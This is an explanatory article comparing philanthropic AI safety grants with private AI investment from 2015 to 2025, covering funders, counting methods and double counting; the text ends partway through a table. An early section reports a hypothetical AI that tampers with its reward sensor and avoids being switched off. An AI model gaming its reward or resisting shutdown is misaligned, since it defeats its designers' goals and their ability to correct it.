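# Philanthropic AI safety funding compared with private AI investment, 2015 to 2025

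## What the two sums are and why they are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Between 2015 and 2025, a small number of philanthropic donors funded most of the safety work done outside companies and governments. Over the same period, investors and large technology firms spent roughly a thousand times as much on building AI. People who write about AI often express one sum as a percentage of the other, and the percentage depends a good deal on what each sum includes.

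"AI safety funding" means money given to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy work or training new researchers. This definition excludes a lot of work that other people would call AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant data last updated in January 2025, leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so a grant to study biased hiring software would not count.

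### Safety work and who pays for it

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for funding the field, focuses mainly on two kinds of risk: misuse, where someone uses a powerful system to do harm, and accidents, where a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant. His example of an accident is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as it can, such as the score in a video game. Outside the game, a capable enough program might find that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set it to the maximum, and avoid being switched off for as long as possible. This would achieve the goal as written but be useless to the designers and possibly dangerous.

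Technical safety researchers look for training methods that avoid such outcomes and for tests that would catch them. By 2024 much of this work dealt with existing models. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that one funder's technical team spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. Companies and governments now use some of these benchmarks to check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or cause a pandemic. Other grants pay for policy research, courses and mentorship. One mentorship program, MATS, trains more than 100 would-be safety researchers a year.

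Companies also fund safety work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four of them (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture) together contribute about $32 million a year, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. It guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied by a typical salary and doubled the result for overheads. The estimate is rough, since the guessed team sizes ranged from 5 to 40 people, and the paper says it is probably too low because companies use far more computing power than nonprofits do. Governments began funding safety work later. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and the US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety research grants over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from a philanthropic donor.

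Donors were the first to fund work on AI risk, although the AI field already had academic and corporate funding in 2015. Karnofsky complained that most of the field's work had nothing to do with reducing risks. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey that Coefficient Giving published under its former name, found two established institutes working on the problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each with a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had also given $10 million for another nonprofit to distribute to researchers. Karnofsky thought that academic researchers had little incentive to engage with the risks and that the interested government funders worked under heavy constraints. A philanthropist could be patient about a technology that might be 20 years away or more than 100.

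Coefficient Giving (2025) has since given a more economic reason. A company that advances AI soon collects the reward itself, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. Competition therefore pushes each company to spend less on safety than everyone together would want. By this argument, companies would still spend something on safety, which is consistent with the safety teams they pay for. Both explanations come from the field's main funder, which was explaining its own choices. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers of a smaller fund also recall few other grantmakers in the field in 2017, but they are not fully independent because they had taken money from the main funder.

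### Four funders

That larger funder is Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Open Philanthropy started in late 2011 as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it supports, and most of the $4 billion or more that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away went to other causes.

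The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who is still its main funder. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organizes assessors, and donors make the gifts the assessors recommend. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2026 round.

Tallinn was also one of five people who founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Musk funded its first academic grant program. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. FLI runs its own campaigns and makes grants. Its *Finances* page shows spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

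The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), founded in 2017, specialized in small grants, often to individuals. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, by the time its managers closed it in 2026. Individuals gave part of that money and larger funders gave much of the rest. In 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer of $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million, according to *EA Funds organisational update*.

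### Investment and capital expenditure

Private AI investment is the money that venture capital firms, private equity firms and similar investors put into AI companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The usual source is Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which counts investments in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives a wider total called corporate AI investment, which adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

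An investor buys part of a company in the hope that the share will be worth more later. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, the new money corresponded on paper to a little over 13% of the company. A donor who gives a researcher $25,000 gets no share or repayment and can hope only for the research itself. Investment therefore depends on expected profit, while giving depends on the donor's judgement of how bad the risks are and whether money can reduce them.

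Not all private AI investment pays for AI research. It may pay for salespeople or office leases, and in an acquisition the money goes to the previous owners, so the company may have no more to spend than before. Some investment also pays for safety work. Investors finance Anthropic, for example, so its safety researchers' salaries fall on the investment side of the comparison.

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers. The main spenders in AI are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They buy these assets for themselves, so the spending need not involve an outside investor. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series, states that the series omits capital expenditure, companies' internal research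 and publicly traded firms, so it understates the world's spending on AI.

Adding capital expenditure to investment would count some dollars twice. Stanford HAI notes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic spend their computing budgets largely on rented cloud capacity. An investor's dollar can go to OpenAI, from OpenAI to a cloud company as rent, and from there into a new data center. It is safer to divide safety funding by each measure separately. "The ratio" means either result for a given year, as a percentage.

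### When a dollar counts, and how often

A grant can be counted by commitment, with its full value in the year of the award, or by spending, in the years when the recipient uses the money. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $11 million to cover five years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts the whole sum in 2021 and attributes the large changes in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to large multi-year grants like this one.

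An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a donor awards a laboratory $10 million in year one, and the laboratory spends $2 million a year for five years. All other donors together give $40 million every year, which their grantees spend immediately. Private AI investment is $50 billion in year one and either stays the same or doubles in year two.

| Method | Year one, investment $50 billion | Year two, investment still $50 billion | Year two, investment $100 billion |
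|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | $50 million, or 0.100% | $40 million, or 0.080% | $40 million, or 0.040% |
| Spending | $42 million, or 0.084% | $42 million, or 0.084% | $42 million, or 0.042% |

If investment stays flat, the ratio by commitment drops by a fifth in year two, even though the laboratory and everyone else are doing as much safety work as before. If investment doubles, the ratio by spending halves, as it should, but the ratio by commitment falls by 60%. Averaging helps in the flat case because both methods give $42 million a year over the five years. It helps less when investment is growing fast, because counting by commitment compares the whole $10 million with the small investment total of year one, while counting by spending compares most of it with the larger totals of later years.

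Funding can reasonably be dated either by when the donor commits the money or by when the money is spent on the work, but funders themselves blur the two. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy "committed" roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, then regrets that this "rate of spending" was too slow. Investment figures have the same ambiguity, since a company may take years to spend what it raises in one round.

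Regranting, where one funder passes on money it received from another, can also cause double counting. The LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. A gross total, which adds up both funders' grants, counts that money once when it reaches the LTFF and again when the LTFF grants it to researchers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* calculates a net total, which counts each dollar once, by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. Some money passes through more intermediaries. SFF's first $2 million went from Tallinn to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, then to SFF, and then to the organizations that used it. Money can also be regranted years after it was first given. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap from funds it treats as an endowment, so a count that includes both Buterin's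 2021 gift and FLI's 2025 grants may well include some of the same money twice.

A nominal figure is in the dollars of its own year, while an inflation-adjusted figure is restated at the prices of a fixed year. Our World in Data converts the AI Index figures to 2021 dollars with the US consumer price index because there is no index of what AI companies buy. The adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought at ordinary prices. They do not measure how many chips or researchers it paid for, and the price of some important AI technology has fallen quickly. Adjusting both sums for inflation in the same way does not change the ratio between them. But if prices have risen by a fifth since the base year, dividing nominal grants by inflation-adjusted investment makes the ratio a fifth too high.

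### What people want the comparison to tell them

Writers have compared the two sums almost since the funding began. The 2016 article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* compared private investment in AI, much of it for self-driving cars, with the much smaller effort to prevent the dangers. Readers of such comparisons mostly want to know whether safety work has kept pace with AI, but the ratio of giving to investment shows only whether donors' giving has grown as fast as investment. The ratio can fall even if giving rises every year, or even if total safety work grows faster than AI because companies and governments fund a larger share of it.

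The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems for the other claim people use it to support, that safety is neglected. Coefficient Giving, which uses neglectedness to choose its causes, defines it as the amount of philanthropic money a cause already attracts, reasoning that an extra dollar goes further where there are few others. That definition doesn't include private investment. When the organization argues that lead poisoning is neglected, it compares the $10 million to $15 million a year that donors used to give with the funding for tuberculosis and malaria, which are also health causes. Berger defines neglectedness a little more broadly, as how much attention a cause gets relative to its importance. Under that definition, investment could serve as a stand-in for the size of the risks. This works if more money brings more powerful systems sooner and the danger grows with them, but less well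 if a safety method, once found, costs about the same to develop whether the industry that uses it spends $50 billion a year or $500 billion.

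## Safety grants counted from funders' published lists

Most large funders of AI safety publish lists of their grants, and adding up the entries is the most direct way to estimate philanthropic funding. Stephen McAleese did this in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, written in 2023 and updated in January 2025 with data for 2024. Before that, there were only scattered estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These estimates can't be combined into a trend because they cover different sets of money and the top of Ord's range is five times the bottom.

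### How McAleese built the series

McAleese picked out the AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the FTX Future Fund (which operated for only part of 2022) and added them up by year. His "Other" category holds a few large cryptocurrency donations. He was interested in research on risks from advanced AI, including risks to humanity's survival, so he looked mainly at funders connected to effective altruism.

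Safety grants are easiest to identify in Open Philanthropy's list, which gives each grant a "focus area", one of which is "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". SFF's list gives the recipient, the amount and a purpose, which is nearly always "general support", so identifying its safety grants requires knowing what each recipient does. McAleese estimated that the LTFF granted about $4.3 million for AI safety in 2023, based on its total of $6.67 million and his judgment that about two-thirds of its grants concerned AI safety. He may have done something similar for SFF in 2024, since his figure of $13.2 million is almost exactly two-thirds of the $19.86 million that SFF distributed in its main round.

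McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total, then counts two-thirds of what the LTFF gives out, the share that usually goes to AI safety. The gifts supplied between 40% and half of the LTFF's money. In 2023 they came to $3.1 million, of which about $2.1 million would go to AI safety if the LTFF kept to its usual share. McAleese's method correctly counts that $2.1 million once and leaves out the rest. The only remaining distortion is in timing, because the LTFF may pass the money on in a later year.

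The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gave to the LTFF. Its grant list shows $675,000 and $1.4 million in the two rounds of 2021, and $692,000 in late 2023. The LTFF's managers confirm the first grant in their report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), which says the $675,000 came from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. McAleese doesn't mention subtracting these gifts. If he didn't, and counted them as SFF safety grants, his total is too high by up to $2.1 million in 2021 and $0.7 million in 2023, which is too little to change the overall result.

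For the two most recent years of the series, the three main funders come out as follows.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| SFF | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4.0 million |
| Together | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

McAleese's full count for 2024 is $111.2 million. The difference comes from smaller sources, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant program and $3 million from a fund that several AI companies set up. Without those three, which are mostly government or company money, his philanthropic total is about $88 million.

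On these figures, giving by the three main funders barely grew between 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $17.6 million more, but SFF gave $16.8 million less. If giving by SFF, the second-largest funder, did fall by more than half, that would be important for the field.

### SFF from 2019 to 2025

Safety grants were mostly not counted from funders' published lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for each grant round through 2024, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives one for 2025. SFF also used to show yearly totals on its home page, and Longterm Wiki saved a copy of them in February 2026. Both sets of figures cover all causes SFF funds.

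| Year | Sum of announced rounds | SFF's home page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | $5 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | $16 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $35 million |

The two columns agree fairly well until 2023, when they begin to move in opposite directions. The announced rounds for 2023 include $9.62 million of grants that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, organized. Tallinn paid for these and asked SFF to include them in its announcement. Without them, the total is $32.7 million, which matches the figure on the home page.

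The 2024 gap has another cause. That year SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, and its grants are not part of any announced round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list shows 28 of them, and they add up to $16.6 million. Adding this to the announced rounds gives $40.6 million, which again matches the home page. (The gap of about $2 million in 2022 has no such obvious explanation.)

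McAleese's two SFF figures cover different sets of grants. His 2023 figure includes Lightspeed. His 2024 figure starts from only the main round, so it omits the Initiative Committee and a $4.1 million round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips to enforce or verify limits on how people use the chips. If Lightspeed and the committee both count, SFF's giving to all causes fell about 4%, from $42.3 million in 2023 to $40.6 million in 2024.

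Estimating how much of the missing 2024 money was for AI safety requires judgement. The committee's largest grant was $4 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for a program called Safe AI for Humanity. It also gave $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, which is hard to count as AI safety. McAleese seems to have assumed that two-thirds of the main round went to safety. If the same share of the committee's money did, along with all of the hardware round, SFF gave about $28 million to safety in 2024. The three funders together would then have given about $96 million, a fifth more than in 2023. This correction is rough, but better than treating the two SFF figures as comparable.

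SFF gave a larger share of its grants to AI in 2025. It recommended $34.33 million to 89 organizations, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of funders from 2026, lists SFF at $35 million. Some of the money went to other causes, including $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $750,000 to the forecasting site Metaculus. Based on the work recipients describe on their websites, between $28.2 million and $30.6 million went to AI, depending on how one counts organizations with several causes. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is 86% of the $34.33 million.

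That 86% is the share for AI, a wider category than AI safety. SFF ran a "Fairness Track" in 2025 alongside its main one, and $3.6 million went to applications that targeted fairness alone, such as a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. McAleese's definition excludes fairness. Removing all of these grants would lower the safety figure to about $26 million, but this probably removes too much, because some of the applicants may also work on severe risks.

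SFF also may not pay all of the money. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, which a recipient can collect only by raising money from other donors. These pledges make up $9.7 million of the round, or 28%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, was recommended for $1.6 million, of which nearly $1.4 million was a matching pledge. If no recipient found matching donors, SFF would distribute $25.2 million to all causes instead of $34.9 million. That is unlikely, since many of these organizations raise money elsewhere anyway, but the conditional pledges mean the 2025 total isn't directly comparable with the ordinary grants of earlier years.

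SFF's grants also include money from other donors. FLI supplied about $1.5 million of the grants in the second round of 2023 and $1 million in the hardware round of 2024. Anyone adding SFF's list to FLI's would need to check that these grants aren't counted twice.

### Grants that cover several years

Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant is $1.67 million, more than six times its median of $257,000. A few very large grants therefore make up most of the yearly total, and the largest often pay for several years of work. The table compares counting a grant's full value in the year of the award, as McAleese does, with spreading it evenly over the years it covers.

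| Grant by Open Philanthropy | Full value in the year of award | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, three years | $30 million in 2017 | $10 million a year |
| MIRI, three years | $3.75 million in 2017 | $1.25 million a year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), five years | $11 million in 2021 | $2.2 million a year |

Counting the whole CHAI grant in 2021, instead of spreading it evenly over the years it covers, adds $8.8 million to that year's total. That is about two-thirds of the roughly $13 million by which McAleese's series grew in an average year.

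The problem is worse in 2017, when the field was smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes the MIRI grant, awarded that October. Counted by commitment, the MIRI and OpenAI grants add $33.75 million to 2017, almost four times the $9 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the entire field spent. The Centre cannot have included the OpenAI grant in full, because one year's installment alone would have exceeded its total.

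Spreading each grant over its term would require looking up every grant separately, because Open Philanthropy's grants database lists a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but no term. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* also warns that organizations account for multi-year grants in different ways, so combining funders' lists may mix different measures even when each looks like a list of awards.

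The known effect is small for the years after 2023. Adding one year of the CHAI grant to Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure raises it from $46 million to $48.2 million, less than 5%. Including other long grants would raise it further, while spreading the new long grants made in 2023 over later years would lower it.

The LTFF has few grants large enough to cause this problem, but its records show a related one. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023 and gives three totals that differ by up to 7%: $13.0 million recommended, $12.16 million paid out and a headline figure of $12.6 million. All three span two calendar years, so they can't go into a yearly series without further work. The fund had grown quickly since 2020, when it spent $1.4 million in the whole year (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021), less than it paid out every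 two months, on average, in the later period. It then shrank to $6.67 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, well below the $8.4 million it had planned for 2024.

### Was the OpenAI grant safety funding?

Whether to count the $30 million grant to OpenAI as safety funding is a matter of judgment. The grant is labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a count based on labels includes it. But OpenAI was building AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", and the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research specifically, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger, less restricted grant instead.

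Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, because it saw OpenAI, founded in 2015, and DeepMind as the two organizations best placed to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. If such systems arrived within 20 years, it argued, a leading developer would have far more influence over the outcome than a group that only studied risks. The grant came with a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role and said that the case for the grant "hinges on" it.

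On this account, the $30 million bought influence over safety at a company-like laboratory, so the grant had a safety purpose. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI did not need the money and was mainly getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety organization. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If that is correct, excluding it would reduce the total counted for the funder's AI safety giving up to that point by more than half.

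Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties make Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant's purpose weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, though they don't show that the stated reasons were insincere.

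A contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, recalls that Karnofsky kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but adds that nobody can easily show what a single board member changed. According to the same discussion, OpenAI did not depend on the grant. Sam Altman, one of its founders, reportedly treated the offer as a welcome extra and would not have minded a refusal. This weakens the charge that Open Philanthropy created a dangerous competitor. It also supports part of Hoffman's point, because an organization that could do without the money had little need to make concessions for it.

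Whether the $30 million grant to OpenAI counts as safety funding depends on whether grants are classified by the donor's purpose or by the recipient's use of the money. The grant counts under the definition "money given to reduce severe risks", which is based on purpose. A definition based on use would count only the part that paid for safety work, which was probably the smaller part and which nobody outside OpenAI could measure. Purpose is the more practical test for a series built from grant lists, since donors state their purposes and general-support money is impossible to trace. But it counts as safety funding $30 million that paid largely for the activity on the other side of the comparison, so it makes sense to show the early years both with and without the grant. The money ran out around 2020, so it does not directly affect whether the ratio fell after 2023. In longer comparisons,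 including it makes the late 2010s look better funded and the growth since then look slower.

### Money that the lists leave out

McAleese thinks his totals are probably too low, because his chart omits smaller funds, academic grants, individual donors and companies' own spending. He roughly estimated some of these. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. About a tenth of that went to charities concerned with the long-term future, and he guessed that AI safety received about $1 million a year. For universities, he estimated another $1 million in a typical year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The top of the range includes safety-related research by professors with no connection to the usual donors, so this estimate, too, depends more on the definition of safety research than on the data.

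A more serious gap is in the data from the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, whose chief executive, Berger, wrote in March 2025 that its database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work. The database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, partly to avoid taking credit for their giving. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money that it raised or directed in 2024. If the same share held for AI, the true figure behind McAleese's $63.6 million would be about $75 million, but there is no strong reason to think that it did. The AI share may have been well below 15%, because the organization's biggest joint project that year was a fund against lead poisoning, which had raised $104 million to spend over four years, partly from Good Ventures. However, Berger says that staff recommended tens of millions of dollars of grants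 to partner donors across nearly all of the organization's causes.

Safety work also appears under other headings. Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program pays for courses, career advice and research mentorship. One of its grantees, BlueDot Impact, teaches online courses about the effects of advanced AI. Another, Arcadia Impact, runs a team of engineers who design tests for Britain's AI Security Institute. Most people would count training new researchers as AI safety funding, but filtering the database by the AI label leaves out the capacity-building program's grants. It also leaves out grants from a forecasting program, started in 2024, that supports some AI safety projects.

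Adding the whole capacity-building program would overcount, because it also serves people working on other catastrophic risks. Grants are also mislabeled in both directions. In the 2025 entries of the Open Philanthropy database, an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research" is labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks", while $2.3 million for Global Shield, a group that lobbies governments about catastrophic risks in general, is counted as AI. Compilers handle this differently. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) uses only Open Philanthropy's AI, pandemic and biosecurity-related science grants in its main graphs of giving for the long-term future, and its author later revised some conclusions when more data came in.

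Late data may also have affected McAleese's 2024 figure of $63.6 million. Berger puts technical AI safety grants alone at roughly $50 million for that year, which would leave less than $14 million for everything else under the AI label, including all policy and governance work. That looks too small, since four entries under the same label came to $16 million in 2025. These were for Oxford's AI governance initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group Epoch AI and a team at MIT that studies AI trends. The simplest explanation is that McAleese made his update in January 2025 and could use only the grants that Open Philanthropy had published by then. It is also possible that policy funding was low in 2024, or that Berger's $50 million includes grants that never reached the database.

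The LTFF's reports have a smaller gap. The fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and the recipients of 52 of them, worth $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish a report on their grant. The fund's totals still include the money, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was for AI safety. This is one reason to estimate the AI safety share with a fixed proportion, such as McAleese's two-thirds.

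Most of these gaps make the count too low. Including partner donors' grants, training programs, late entries and SFF's Initiative Committee would raise the 2024 figure, and only a few corrections, such as removing mislabeled grants, would lower it. The published lists are therefore more useful as a minimum for recent years than as a measure of the true level. Coefficient Giving later reported far more AI giving than its database would suggest.

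## Large single gifts: Musk, cryptocurrency donors and FTX

Some of the largest gifts to AI safety came from donors who gave once or for only a few months. Three cases are big enough to change a year's total: Elon Musk's $10 million in 2015, the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, and the FTX Future Fund's grants in 2022, made before FTX collapsed. It is less clear how much of the money reached safety work, and when.

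### Musk's $10 million

Musk gave the money to FLI, then about a year old, to pay for research grants. FLI made more than 30 grants in 2015, mostly to university researchers. A team at Berkeley studied how to align AI systems with human values, one at Stanford worked on detecting when a system is about to fail, and one at Carnegie Mellon looked for ways to explain the decisions of complex systems. A few grants fall outside a strict definition of AI safety, such as one to Stanford on the transition to an economy with AI.

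FLI's tax filings, which ProPublica republishes, show $2.1 million of income and $1.7 million of spending in 2015, far less than Musk's $10 million. From 2015 to 2018 FLI reported $10.4 million of income and $9.4 million of spending, so Musk probably paid in installments, although some of the money may have reached researchers without passing through FLI's accounts. The income also includes gifts from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy, which gave $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018 for general support.

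The whole $10 million belongs to 2015 if gifts are counted when they are committed. This makes 2015 look unusually well funded, since the gift alone exceeds the $9 million estimate for the entire field in 2017. Counting by spending reduces FLI's part of the 2015 total to at most $1.7 million, and less after allowing for the researchers' delay in using their grants. The spending figure better reflects how much work people did that year. A series based on commitments can still use $10 million, as long as it doesn't also count the grants FLI made from that money.

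### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Together these gifts were more than five times the three-year grant that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2017. MIRI does its own research, so the main question is whether to count the $19.6 million in 2021, when it was committed, or in the later years when it was spent.

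Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is much harder to count. He gave Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, to an organization that had taken in less than $500,000 the year before. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes the organization at that time as largely volunteer-run, with a "bare handful" of staff. Intellispect, another site that republishes tax filings, shows that FLI valued its non-cash gifts for 2021 at $665.9 million.

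That figure is what the gifts were worth on paper when they arrived. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which leaves $542.3 million. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million of investment losses in 2022, which would leave $391.5 million if all of them came from the gifts. The accounts don't separate the tokens from whatever FLI bought with the proceeds, so the amount it got for the tokens could be anywhere between those two totals. Buterin said in March 2026 that FLI had cashed out about $500 million, which is within this range, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected it to get no more than $10 million to $25 million.

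McAleese leaves the $665 million out of his chart but includes a $25 million cryptocurrency donation to FLI. This donation is probably part of Buterin's gift rather than a separate one, because FLI's contributions other than non-cash gifts totaled only $4.6 million in 2021 and $21,898 in 2022. If so, McAleese's series already counts a small part of Buterin's gift.

### Where FLI's money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accounts list its income and spending for each year since the gift. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from its *Audited Financial Statements*, and the 2025 figures come from its *Financial Statements*.

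| Year | Contributions received | Grants made | Total spending, including grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $13.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $372.7 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $26.7 million | $46.2 million |

At least half of the 2022 grant money in this table went to organizations that FLI had just set up. If all of it is counted as ordinary grants, 2022 would be the biggest year for AI safety funding by a wide margin. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to the Future of Life Foundation. It dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' tax filings place them in 2022. Kindora doesn't list recipients for the other $185 million or so.

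The Lightcone Foundation had no employees in 2022, and all four of its board members also sat on FLI's board. Its filing, republished by Siviq, shows a single grant that year, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity from which the donor recommends later gifts. The Future of Life Foundation spent nothing in 2022, according to Siviq. So none of the $187.6 million that FLI granted to the two foundations had clearly reached anyone doing safety work by the end of the year.

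Lightcone then returned some of the money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The contributions FLI received in 2023 and 2024 were almost entirely investments, worth $4.25 million and $21.05 million respectively, and Kindora lists two grants from Lightcone to FLI for exactly those amounts. In 2025 Lightcone supplied $45.2 million, nearly all of FLI's income. FLI reports that individual and new donors gave it only $85,000 in 2024. It also writes that it covers its costs from an endowment, most of which Lightcone seems to hold.

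Kindora lists a further $6.5 million from FLI to Lightcone. This grant must belong to 2023, because it appears neither in Lightcone's receipts for 2022 nor in FLI's grants for 2024. Without it, FLI's grants to others in 2023 drop from $9.2 million to $2.7 million.

Anyone adding up all these records could therefore count the same dollar four times: as Buterin's gift in 2021, FLI's grant to Lightcone in 2022, Lightcone's grant to FLI in 2025 and FLI's grant to a research group later that year.

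FLI also works on issues other than AI. Of the $13.4 million it gave to organizations in 2021, only $120,000 was clearly for AI policy. That grant went to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. Another $3.25 million went to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools". The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that holds Lightcone's donor-advised fund, received $10 million, which may also have sat in an account before being spent.

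The 2024 grants are easier to classify. Siviq lists $6.3 million to US organizations, of which about $2.7 million was clearly for AI. The largest of these AI grants was $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About $0.8 million went to nuclear war research and biodiversity conservation. Another grant of $2.5 million covered several projects, including the youth group Encode, the journalism organization Tarbell and more research on nuclear war. The AI share was therefore between 42% and 81%, depending mostly on how one divides the $2.5 million grant.

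FLI also spends money on AI outside its grants. In 2024 it paid a contractor $1.5 million for research on securing computing hardware, which is as much safety work as what many grants fund. Its spending on marketing and communications tripled from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. Buterin has criticized FLI for moving from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. This change probably raises the share of FLI's spending that counts as safety funding, since the definition includes policy work but not nuclear research.

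### The total for 2021

The effect of Buterin's gift on the 2021 total depends on the size of that year's other donations. These came to at least $43.5 million: MIRI's $19.6 million, Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and about $12.9 million from SFF, assuming two-thirds of its grants went to AI safety. The real figure was higher because this leaves out Open Philanthropy's other grants, but the minimum is enough to compare the methods.

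| How the gift to FLI counts | Added to 2021 | Total for 2021, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0 | $43.5 million |
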